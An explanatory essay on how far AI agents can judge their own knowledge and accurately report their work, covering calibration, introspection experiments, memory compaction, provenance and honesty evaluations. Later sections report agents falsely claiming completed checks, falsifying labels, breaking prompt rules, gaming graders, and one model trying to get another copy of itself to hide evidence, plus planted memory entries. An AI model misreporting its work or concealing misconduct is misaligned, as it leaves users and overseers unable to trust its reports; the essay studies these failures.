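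This is hard to reconcile with the claim that words of uncertainty have no internal signal behind them. In these models, refusals depended on such a signal, and strengthening it also disrupted the attention that normally retrieves facts about a name. The researchers had found the features in the base model, before chat training, so teaching it to say "I don't know" seems to have used a signal that was already there.

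However, the signal indicates whether the model recognises the company's name, which doesn't establish that it knows the date the manager asked about. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an earlier Anthropic study, which found that the mechanism for recognising a name seemed to operate separately from the one that retrieves facts about it. If Harlow Valves appears in hundreds of parts catalogues but none gives its founding year, a model could recognise the name and make up a year instead of declining to answer. Asking about a firm the model doesn't recognise at all might therefore be safer.

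### Tests that don't rely on what the model says

Models are trained on a great deal of human writing about doubt, so they can describe their own uncertainty convincingly whether or not the description reflects anything inside the model. Researchers can't ask animals how sure they are, so they give the animals the option to skip trials. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted this method for models released between early 2024 and August 2025.

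In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's score by either answering each question or passing it to a teammate. It has already seen the teammate's record on similar questions. A model with a usable sense of what it knows should keep the questions it can answer and give the teammate the rest. Ackerman tested the models on the same questions beforehand so he could compare each decision with whether the model had answered correctly. He also controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, and for some models he controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

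Many models did better than those signs could explain, and newer ones generally did better than older ones. But the effect was weak. After the controls, the highest correlation between being right beforehand and choosing to answer was 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the remaining variation in the decisions. Where Ackerman could use the model's answer probabilities to measure its confidence, the best correlation was nearly 0.5, or about a quarter of the variation.

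The models also misread visible signs of which questions they could answer. Several handed more of the questions with numerical answers to the teammate, although they had done better than average on those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, used the teammate well enough for the pair to beat both the model alone and the teammate alone, on two of the four question sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points. A person with the same raw confidence signal might have gained more from it.

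A second game tested whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model saw a question it had already answered, was told that its answer had been wrong, and had to give a different one without seeing the original. In other trials, Ackerman told it that its answer had been lost in transmission. Models that could predict their own answers should have changed them far more often when told they were wrong. The best models showed at most half of the change that perfect prediction would have produced. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini gave results on both question sets that random guessing, added noise or deliberately implausible answers could not explain. These were not the models that did best at delegating, so sensing that one can answer and knowing what one would answer look like different skills.

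### Probabilities, words and repeated answers

These experiments use three signs of a model's confidence: the probabilities the network computes, the confidence the model states in words, and the agreement between several of its answers to the same question. Further training affects each of them differently.

A model's internal probabilities are the most direct measure of its confidence, but they apply to wording rather than to answers. The probability of a single answer can be divided between "Washington" and "George Washington", which is why Kadavath and colleagues got their best results with lettered options. Training with human feedback made their models less well calibrated. They largely fixed this on several tests by changing the temperature, a single setting that spreads probability more evenly across the options or concentrates it. This suggests that training had made the probabilities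 too extreme without destroying the information in them. Ackerman found that models that wrote out their reasoning first tended to end with nearly all the probability on one option, even when that option was wrong. Several companies don't release the probabilities, and he could not get them for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1.

Anyone can ask a model how confident it is, but the model generates "90% sure" as it generates any other phrase, and further training largely determines how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. According to Lindsey's review, earlier researchers trained GPT-3 to state calibrated percentages, and the calibration held up moderately well on new kinds of question. Others found that larger models trained with human feedback could state calibrated confidence without special preparation. The same sort of training can also push a model towards answering regardless. In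 the Delegate Game, OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering for themselves rather than delegating to a teammate, even when they had seen that the teammate was better.

Asking a model the same question several times can show whether it is guessing, without access to its internals or an honest self-description. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which revealed a guess that no single answer would have. Kadavath and colleagues found that showing a model many of its own answers improved its judgment of any one of them, and a two-answer check also helped all four models in the February 2026 abstention experiment. Agreement is a poor guide when a model has learned the same error from many pages, because it will repeat the error every time. Training that concentrates probability on one answer should also make repeated answers agree more, whether right or wrong,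 so five matching answers from a model with much of this training may be weaker evidence of knowledge than five from a model that has only been pretrained.

The reliability of a confidence percentage in the agent's report depends on how the agent was trained. The manager can also ask for the founding year several times in fresh sessions. If the answers differ, the agent probably doesn't know the year. Getting 1987 every time is weaker evidence that 1987 is correct, because the agent could be repeating the same mistake.

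### Chatbots that answer anyway

In early 2026 the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, published a test of chatbots on questions about UK public services, such as how to apply for universal credit. The test used more than 22,000 prompts and compared the replies with official government sources. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that many answers were correct, but quality varied a good deal, especially on specialised or less common queries. The chatbots rarely admitted that they didn't know something and attempted every query, even when the answer was incomplete or wrong.

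Some of the errors would have cost people money. Llama 3.1 8B stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. GPT-OSS-20B gave wrong conditions for Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died.

The other models Computer Weekly names are Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o. None was the strongest available. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o date from 2024, GPT-OSS-20B is small enough to run on a good home computer, and the Haiku and Flash models are their makers' cheaper lines. The study is fair evidence about chatbots a council might choose to save money, but weaker evidence about the best models of late 2026.

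In Artificial Analysis's test of November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate because it mostly declined the questions it couldn't answer. Yet when asked about public services, it was among the chatbots that tried to answer everything. The type of question may explain the difference. A short factual question has one answer, which a model either has or lacks. A question about benefits calls for a page of advice, and a model that is uncertain about one condition can still write most of the page correctly and never decline to answer. Reports by AI agents are much more like the page of advice than the short answer.

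### Putting internal states into words

To find out whether a model's account of itself is true, a researcher needs to know what was going on inside it. In experiments at Anthropic that first appeared in 2025, Lindsey addressed this by inserting a concept himself. He recorded a model's internal activity when it was about to discuss a word such as "dust", then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a representation of the concept. He added this representation to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, told the model that he might be injecting thoughts, and asked whether it noticed one.

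A report counted as a success only if the model said it had noticed an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then named the word correctly. This ruled out cases where the model inferred the injection from its own output, such as repeated mentions of dust. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to notice one. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

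These two rates make its reports lopsided as evidence. Imagine 100 trials with an injection and 100 without. The model says "yes" about 20 times and is right each time. It says "no" about 180 times, and in 80 of those cases there was something to detect. So a "yes" is worth a lot, while a "no" is right only 56% of the time, little better than a coin toss. (The "yes" is probably a little less reliable than this, since zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.)

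Another experiment is closer to everyday work because it tests the model on what it has said itself. The researchers forced a random word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered, correctly, that the word was an accident. But if they had also injected the representation of bread into its earlier activity, it more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Injecting the representation after the reply had no such effect, so the model was using a trace of its earlier processing to answer. This is more than Kadavath and colleagues thought possible in their setup in 2022. However, the trace could be false, and the model explained a false one just as readily.

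Further training also affected how well models detected injected thoughts. Models that had only been pretrained did no better than chance, and versions of Claude with different final training, meant to reduce refusals, sometimes reported thoughts that nobody had injected. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and the setting as unnatural. Users don't inject thoughts, and detecting an injected thought is a different task from noticing that a founding year is a guess.

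In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which helps to explain why such reports are so patchy. They averaged over a thousand texts to find, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. They call the set of these patterns the J-space. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the pattern for "soccer" was active before the model answered. When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model said rugby.

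They then split the model's full representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and everything else. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6 or 7% of the variation. Yet when they swapped that part for another concept's, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else at the same strength. So most of what a model represents about a concept has almost no direct effect on what it says about its own thinking.

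Models recall simple facts mostly through processing they can't report on. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the J-space, which holds what a model can report, plays little role in simple recall or fluent writing. When researchers removed its contents, the model still extracted facts from passages about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning collapsed. In one demonstration, they gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French but kept writing fluent Spanish.

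The boundary between what a model can and can't report may be less sharp than it appears from these figures, because the company was studying its own models and the method only finds concepts that fit into a single word or word part. But if the result holds, an agent that retrieves 1987 in one step has little to draw on when asked how it got there, though it can still produce an explanation, as the Spanish passage produced "French".

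### Memory for sources

A person who has forgotten where she read something may still remember reading it. A model has no known equivalent for the facts in its weights, because training keeps no record of sources. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) shows that models do retain a faint imprint of the order of their training texts, which a tester can detect from outside. But detecting an imprint across many texts is very different from a model recalling that a given date came from a company filing.

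An easier task, though still a difficult one, is to identify whether an answer came from the model's weights or from a document in its context. If an agent has opened a page that gives 1987 and its weights also favour 1987, the answer is the same either way, so the page's presence doesn't prove that the agent used it.

*Context or Knowledge* (October 2026) examines how a model reports whether its answer came from its context or its training. The model might compare the answer with what it learned in training and infer the source from the match. That would be a reasonable guess made afterwards, like a person deciding she must have looked up a phone number because she never remembers them. Or it might read a trace that it left in its stored intermediate results while answering, which would be closer to memory. The experiments link such a trace to the choice of source, even when the instructions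 pushed the other way. A model could therefore draw on this trace, but it is held in the context's temporary storage and disappears with it.

The ability seems to weaken with time well before that. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether six Gemma 3 and Llama models could distinguish what they had produced from what someone had given them. They were almost perfect when asked straight away. After a delay filled with other conversation, the pattern reversed, and they did better on items they had been given than on their own. When the researchers corrected them, their accuracy and confidence diverged. These are fairly small models, but an agent that has worked through several hundred steps always faces such a delay, and the items it would most need to recognise are the ones it made up.

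Researchers with access to a model's internals are instead trying to use them to identify the source of its answers. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) builds test cases in which a model can draw only on a document or only on its stored knowledge, so researchers know the true source and can check their readings against it. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) compares internal activity on documents that were in the training data with activity on documents that were not. It finds differences on average but warns that they can't certify the source of any single answer.

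The claim that models cannot audit themselves is therefore too strong about confidence, because models have internal signals that track whether they are likely to be right. They use these signals weakly and unevenly, though further training can teach them to act on them. Most of the detailed evidence comes from models older than Claude Opus 5.5 and the other current leaders, and newer models generally did better in these tests, so the signals may have improved. The claim is close to right about sources, since no study here shows a model that can reliably identify where a recalled fact came from. If the manager wants to know whether a figure came from the accounts, the agent or its software has to record the source when it reads the figure.

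## The notes and records an AI agent keeps

The agent read the supplier's loss in last year's accounts rather than recalling it from the model's weights, but the reported figure still depended on what happened between the reading and the report. Suppose page 14 of Harlow Valves' accounts gives a pre-tax loss of £2.4 million. The agent reads the page in the morning, works through several hundred other documents, and writes its report in the evening.

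While the page is in the context, a good model can usually find the loss figure. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) put up to 7,000 short facts about drugs into Claude Sonnet 4.5's context, and the model answered every question about them correctly, even when the facts were easy to confuse. At 8,000 facts, the text no longer fitted and the request failed. Real working material is messier than a list of facts, and models often handle it worse as it grows. *Slipstream* (2026) cites accuracy losses of 13.9% to 85% in long contexts that still contained everything relevant. Agent software therefore tends to shorten the context well before it is full. After that, the agent has the loss figure only if something else has preserved it.

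### Four ways to carry a fact forward

The simplest design keeps everything in a long context. This preserves the exact wording, but the model has to process the whole context for every answer. Zahn and Chana put the cost at $0.57 per question with 7,000 facts in the context, compared with $0.002 for looking up one fact in a database.

Many agents use compaction instead. A language model summarises the work so far, and the software replaces the earlier text with the summary. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both do this, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026). Some software waits until the context is nearly full, by which time old errors may have influenced many steps. Other software summarises at fixed intervals, which can interrupt a half-finished subtask, as *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out. On a long job,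 each new summary covers the previous summary and whatever has happened since, as *RECAP* (2026) sets out formally. The earliest work is therefore summarised again in every round.

Notes in a file keep the agent's original wording, but the agent has to decide to write them and, later, to read them. *Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) describes a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 5 that had four useful notes in a store, working tools for reading them and instructions to do so. The agent never read them in 114 turns, but it used them when the software put them into its context automatically. The study covered only a few runs, and Saha had built the software.

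A searchable database can hold far more than a file that the agent reads from top to bottom, because it stores many short entries and returns only the few that resemble the question. Most such systems convert each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and return the entries whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

### What a summary leaves out, and what it adds

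A model that summarises has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the manager will ask. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) lists details that later questions often depend on but that rarely seem important at the time, such as exact values, units, dates, negations and rejected options. "A pre-tax loss of £2.4 million, after a one-off pension payment" could become "Harlow is loss-making", which is true but leaves out the amount and the reason. No processing of the summary can recover them, because a text can't contain more information about an answer than the text it was made from.

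Zahn and Chana had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compress 2,000 facts, about 111,000 characters, into 3,000 characters. It then answered 40% of their questions correctly and, encouragingly, said it didn't have the information for the other 60% rather than making up answers. It is hard to accept that the 40% applies to all 2,000 facts, since 3,000 characters have room for only about 55 of them at full length.

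Summaries can also add details. *Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction* (2026) tests what happens when an assistant translates a support ticket into a note and the software then deletes the ticket. For example, a ticket might mention a grandmother. If the note's language has no neutral word for "grandmother", the note has to say whether she is maternal or paternal. Someone who has only the note can't tell that the translation added this detail.

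A bigger source of additions is the instructions that agent software gives the summarising model. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 sets of these instructions and found that 21 ask for decisions or next steps as well as a record of events. They then analysed 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote under the instructions of OpenClaw, a widely used agent system. Only 3.4% of the entries recording exact identifiers lacked a source in the tools' output or the previous summary, but 67.7% of the to-do items lacked one. (Their automatic judge tends to miss sources, so the true shares are probably lower.)

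A plan doesn't need a source in the way a figure does, but the agent later reads both in the same list and can't tell them apart. In one task, a user asked the agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the action carried out a specific summary entry, and nothing the tools had returned supported 22 of those entries. Such entries are often harmless, though. An average summary contained about four unsupported decisions or to-do items, yet more than four-fifths of all runs succeeded.

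### How long a detail survives

Suppose each summary has a 95% chance of keeping the £2.4 million figure correct. The chance that the figure is still correct after two summaries is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. After five it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and after 14 it is below half.

This calculation assumes that every summary carries the same risk, whatever happened in earlier ones. The assumption fails when some details are more vulnerable than others. If a model always keeps 90 details out of 100 and keeps each of the other ten half the time, it keeps 95% on average in the first round. The vulnerable details soon disappear, and after five rounds about 90% of the original details remain, rather than 77%.

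In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) found a steep early loss of this kind. They put ten software conversations through three rounds, each a summary followed by a long stretch of new work. They asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, 1,146 questions about the original conversations. It got 90.1% right with the full text, 43.2% after one round and 36.8% after three. If every round had cut accuracy by the same proportion as the first, it would have fallen to about 10%. Some of the loss may be because the small model had difficulty finding answers among so much new text.

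Losses can also speed up when an agent summarises repeatedly. Zahn and Chana gave Claude 20 project rules, such as a ban on a popular caching program. On average, 91% of the rules survived one round of summarising, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. If 91% of the remaining rules had survived each round, 75% would have been left after three. Claude kept working, gave no sign that it had lost rules, and broke some of them.

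The assumption also fails when details disappear together. Saha showed ten invented facts to an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, deleted the file they came from, and forced 108 summaries. Of these, 106 contained none of the facts. The other two contained all ten, after one of the agent's searches had accidentally brought them back into the context. If ten details each had an independent 77% chance of survival, all ten would survive only about 8% of the time, and the manager would usually find seven or eight. If they survive or disappear as a block, she finds all ten 77% of the time and none the rest of the time. In an early trial, the first summary included a claim that the agent had kept all ten facts, but it contained none of them.

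Summaries can preserve a wrong detail just as well as a right one. If one summary turns £2.4 million into £24 million, the next may copy the mistake exactly. In a second run, Saha's agent lost track of its task, an audit of 64 files in 16 phases, and began working on "Phase 52: Files 203–206". The summaries passed on this invented numbering.

### Current models on real tasks

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how a single summary affects an agent's work. The researchers took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts and stopped the agent partway through each. One of 12 recent models then compressed the history to about a tenth of its length, and the same agent carried on from the summary. On average, it finished only 56.7% of the tasks. It finished the most, 68.5%, with summaries by Claude Opus 5, followed by 65.5% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. With GPT-5.6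 Sol, it finished 59.5%.

The agent could take no more steps than the original successful run, so some of these failures reflect the tight limit rather than missing information. The comparison between types of work is probably more reliable than the headline figure. In web research, the success rate fell from 52.9% when the summary came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it came three-quarters of the way through. In programming, it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, partly because the code the agent had already written was still in its files. Vetting a supplier is much more like web research, where the findings exist only in the agent's context unless it saves them.

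When a summary left out something essential, the agent more often repeated work. That wastes money, but it gives the agent another chance to find the missing fact. Agents that stopped too early were more likely to be working from a summary that presented a tentative idea as settled. Stopping early is worse for the manager, because she gets what looks like a finished report.

One remedy is to keep the original text as well. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, had a very small model read a long document containing twelve facts. When each summary overwrote the last, the model recalled 33% to 56% of the facts. When the software archived the text and searched it for each question, recall stayed near 95%, however often compaction occurred. Larger models should lose less, but being able to go back to the source is an advantage for a model of any size.

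### Stale, merged and misplaced entries

One problem with archives is that they can keep outdated facts alongside the corrections. Suppose Harlow files corrected accounts that put the loss at £1.9 million. The agent's database now contains two figures, and both match the manager's question equally well. *StaleBench* (2026) tests this with real facts that changed, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. With both versions stored, a similarity search returned the old one 53% of the time.

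When an agent updates a record, the software can overwrite the old entry or keep it and mark it as out of date. Keeping it is safer because someone can then undo a mistaken update. *MindMemOS* (2026) archives the older entry and links it to its replacement, but its own example shows the danger of trusting the newest entry. An early entry correctly identifies Nobuhiro Watsuki as the creator of the manga *Rurouni Kenshin*, and a later one credits him with *The Fairly OddParents*, an American cartoon. Under the test's rules, the later entry replaces the earlier one, so the system archives the true statement and treats the false one as current.

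Many databases also merge related entries to save space. A note about Harlow Valves Ltd and another about its parent company, Harlow Valves Holdings, could become a single note about "Harlow" that attributes one company's loss to the other. *MEMOIR* (2026) describes some safeguards. The merging model must preserve conflicting statements instead of choosing between them, and the merged note replaces the originals only if it passes three checks:

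- At least 60% of the votes from a panel of automatic judges find that nothing is missing.
- The note keeps at least 45% of the originals' meaningful words.
- It is at least 10% shorter than the originals combined.

A note could pass the last two checks and still have lost the word "Holdings", so a great deal depends on the judges.

An accurate entry doesn't help an agent if its search returns a different one. Zahn and Chana tested embedding search on facts that differed only in a detail, such as the same drug's effect on two proteins. The right fact came first 20% of the time, no better than a random pick among the similar ones. Looking up the exact name and property found the right fact every time.

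The agent still has to use the entry sensibly. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), adding any of several memory systems made models worse at judging objective facts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 74% to between 56% and 63%. *STALE* (2026) found, across 400 scenarios, that a model could recognise a memory as out of date and still not act on the new information. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory had wrongly linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling. The agent recognised that the answer to a sum was 61, but doubled it and gave 122.

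### What the memory benchmarks measure

The best-known test of long-term memory is *LongMemEval* (2024), which asks chat assistants about earlier conversations. It covers five abilities: extracting a fact, combining information from several sessions, reasoning about time, handling updates, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. The histories are about 115,000 tokens (pieces of text) long, according to *When Does Memory Help?* (2026).

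*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports a score of 95.6% for its own system with GPT-5.5 and calls the benchmark nearly saturated. But *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports only 58% and 66% for its best memory system, using two smaller models. With the larger of these, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, putting the whole history in the context did slightly better than the memory system. A score therefore depends on the combination of memory system, model and test set-up, and the manager shouldn't assume it will carry over to her agent.

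LongMemEval is also easier than vetting a supplier because, as *Beyond Recall* (2026) notes, somebody stated every answer in the conversation. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) comes closer to an agent's work, with 451 questions about the recorded activity of web-browsing agents. Those records contain between 25 million and 115 million tokens.

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) checks each stage of a memory system separately, because a final score doesn't show where an error began. The researchers generated years of conversations for 20 imaginary users, with about 15,000 details worth remembering. After each session, they checked what the system had stored and updated, then asked questions, which GPT-4o answered from the retrieved entries. The table gives the results for the shorter version of the test.

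| Memory system | Details stored | Accuracy of stored entries | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 62% | 67% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 61% | 26% | 53% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 16% | 54% |
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 5% | 35% |
| Zep | not measurable | not measurable | 47% | 55% |

Nearly all the failed updates were omissions. If a system never stored a user's old job, it had nothing to update when she got a promotion. Some stored errors came from the assistant's side of the conversation. In one example, the assistant wrongly recalled that a user's friends Linda and Mark had supported her. She corrected this to Linda and Joseph, but the system still stored Mark. MemOS, which stored the most, was also the worst at ignoring false statements that the user had never confirmed, filtering out only 45% of them.

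Some of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, so MemOS's first place deserves some caution. GPT-4o was an old model by then, and a newer one might answer better from the same entries, but it still couldn't use a detail that the system had never stored.

### Comparing the notes with the log

At the end of the job, the agent's notes might read, "Register checked, no problems. Loss £2.4m." The manager can compare the agent's own account with the software's log. If the log contains no request to the company register, or only one that returned an error, the manager knows the note is wrong. A successful request shows that the agent consulted the register, though not that it understood the reply or that the register was correct.

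In Saha's experiment with the ten facts, the agent had no memory store and its last summary contained none of the facts, yet its final report listed all ten correctly. Anyone who had only the report would have concluded that the agent's memory worked. The session record showed that the agent had broken a rule repeated in every prompt, searched the software's saved files and copied the facts from there. Saha declared the result invalid. In other runs, the session record captured only some of the notes that the software inserted, and Saha needed a second log from the memory program to fill the gaps.

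There is no comparable check for a fact in a model's weights. According to the HaluMem paper, users can't directly open, correct or delete what a model learned in training. They can do all three with a stored note, so the manager can open the entry for Harlow's loss, compare it with page 14, correct it, and look for later entries that repeat the mistake.

She can do this only if the entry has kept its provenance, the record of where the information came from. Zahn and Chana store each fact in four parts: the subject, the property, the value and the provenance. For Harlow, the subject is the company's name, the property is its pre-tax loss, the value is £2.4 million, and the provenance is the page the figure came from and the time the agent read it. Without the provenance, she can't tell whether the entry came from the accounts, a news story or the model's weights. If the software has also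 deleted the original page, the entry is almost as hard to audit as the weights are. It is better for the software, not the model, to fill in the source, because a model can make up a page number as easily as a founding year.

Provenance can also show when a note is out of date. Saha's system records which file a note refers to and adds a warning if the file has changed since. It also labels each note as written by an AI session and not endorsed by a human. A similar system could warn the manager's agent that Harlow had filed new accounts.

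Letting people correct an agent's memory also lets them corrupt it. Someone with an interest in the supplier could try to plant a false entry, and Saha cites research in which planted entries had no effect until a later task triggered them. Simple filters did not reliably stop them. If the software records where each entry came from and when, an investigator can at least find the other entries from the same source.

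## What AI agents say about their own work

In 2023, ChatGPT invented court cases for two lawyers, who cited them in a brief against the airline Avianca. Magnus reports that the judge called the cases "non-existent judicial opinions with fake quotes and citations". When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it made a false statement about its own work, saying it had confirmed them in legal databases that it couldn't reach. A true answer might have let the lawyer catch the mistake.

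When an AI agent says it checked the register, or a programming agent says it ran the tests (small programs that check whether its code works), the claim is often true. But such claims can be wrong in several ways, and a reader who sees only the final report can't tell which one applies.

### How a false claim comes about

Agents sometimes report actions they never took. Reports on suppliers usually include a line about the register, so an agent may write one without checking the register. The log would then contain no request to it. Developers describe such faults in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. *Reward Hacking*, part of an unofficial summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists made-up input data and citations of sources the model had not consulted. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, from the same summary, describes a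 model claiming to have tools it didn't have.

In other cases the agent tries to do a check and fails. Suppose the register's website returned an error, so the agent searched the web, found Harlow Valves in a trade directory and wrote "register checked". The manager would want to know about the error, because a dissolved company can stay in a trade directory for years.

An agent can also lose track of what it has done. If a summary of its earlier work turns the to-do item "check the register" into "register checked", an agent with only the summary has no reason to doubt it and repeats the error in its final report.

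Training can make false claims more common, even if developers don't intend it. After pretraining, developers have an agent attempt many tasks, score each attempt, and train the agent to be more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring ones. If the register is down during one of these tasks, the grader might give half a point if the agent reports the problem, a full point if the agent falsely claims the check went through and isn't caught, and zero if it is caught. On average, the false claim then scores higher whenever the grader catches fewer than half of such claims. If the grader instead deducts a point for each false claim it catches, the false claim still scores higher when the grader catches fewer than a quarter.

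### Mistakes and deception

A false claim can also be what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", which differs from a mistake or a lie in that the speaker doesn't care whether it is true. Magnus thinks everything a chatbot writes is bullshit in this sense, because a chatbot has a model of how people talk but no independent connection to the world they talk about. This description fits ChatGPT's assurance to the lawyer well, but it fits less well when an agent has an error message in its context, reports success anyway and then hides the evidence.

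An agent's false report is a mistake if the agent lacked the information that would have corrected it, and deceptive if the agent had that information and misreported it in a way that served its goal. This working definition leaves open whether models have beliefs. The distinction matters because better notes can prevent many mistakes but do little about deception. Asking a deceptive agent whether it really did the work is also of little use.

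The log can often show what information the agent had when it wrote its report. If the register returned an error two steps earlier, the error was almost certainly still in the agent's context. If the error came 300 steps and three summaries earlier, the agent is more likely to have lost track of it.

The direction of an agent's false reports is also a clue to their cause. A careless bookkeeper sometimes records a payment that never arrived and sometimes misses one that did. That kind of carelessness doesn't explain an agent that often claims success after failing but never claims failure after succeeding. The pattern doesn't prove deception, because people who write reports usually report success, and a model that imitates them will err in the same direction.

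Experimenters can also look for deception by changing something that should affect a deceptive agent more than a mistaken one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an experiment by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo had models label data in a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Apollo then ran Astra another 20,000 times with prompts that explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. At the earlier rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels, but none did.

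So Astra could label the data correctly, but whether it did depended on what it had read about the consequences. The explanation could have just made it more careful, which would also reduce honest mistakes. But when answering some follow-up questions, Astra repeated its false claims to a human or withheld corrections, which carelessness explains less easily.

Attempts to hide something are even stronger evidence, because an agent that had merely lost track of its work would have no reason to make them. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, noted in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour. In some of the incidents that OpenAI had shared with METR, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

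Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look for signs of concealment there. According to *Section 4a*, another part of the summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic regularly found internal representations of rule-breaking and concealment while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. A company that only uses the model can't make this check. It can see what the agent did, but OpenAI acknowledges that when misbehaviour is subtle, it often isn't possible to tell from actions alone whether it was deliberate or an honest mistake.

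### Comparing claims with what happened

One of OpenAI's tests resembles the lawyer's situation in 2023. OpenAI gives a model a task that would normally need a web search, makes the search tool unavailable and checks whether the model mentions this in its final message. OpenAI knows that no search took place, so it doesn't need to trust the model's account. When the models were allowed to reason as much as possible, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. On a slightly revised version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model in the same family as Astra.

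Another test gives agents programming tasks and counts the misleading statements in their final messages. These include false claims that the agent completed an action, had access to a tool, verified a result or still had work running in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. On the revised version of the test, it made them nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol.

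These are large improvements, but ratios don't show how common false claims are. A fourfold difference could mean 40% versus 10%, or 4% versus 1%. The rates also wouldn't apply to ordinary work, because OpenAI chose the programming tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage dishonesty in its own products.

OpenAI tested models on something closer to ordinary work by replaying 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its programming agent. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation, had a new model take the last turn and used another model to simulate the tools' responses. An automatic monitor looked for misconduct and graded its severity. It flagged minor misconduct, such as overstating confidence or claiming too much success, in 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. More serious flags were rare, with 34 for Astra and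 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The monitor raised a minor flag in about one task in seven, but it tracks 11 kinds of misconduct, many of which have nothing to do with what the agent tells the user, so that figure is not the rate of false reports. OpenAI says flags for deception and concealed uncertainty were among those that fell. Even minor flags still matter to someone who reads dozens of agent reports a week, since "claiming too much success" could easily describe the line about the register.

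Anthropic's evidence on its newest model is more general. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced that the model had the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had widened its testing to include longer tasks and impossible ones, and it concedes that the testing "still has limits". But the manager can't tell from a good score on a broad audit how often the model falsely claims to have checked something. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low, but that is a different risk. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but concentrated on whether the model could speed up AI research and did not assess its alignment.

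More specific figures exist for earlier Claude models. Digital Applied (2026), a commercial website, reports from Anthropic's June 2026 card that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its programming work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If both figures are right, Fable 5's reports deserve much more trust than Sonnet 4.6's, even though the same company made both models and both were in use in 2026. However, the figures are second-hand, and a rate measured on test tasks may not hold for the work a company gives the model.

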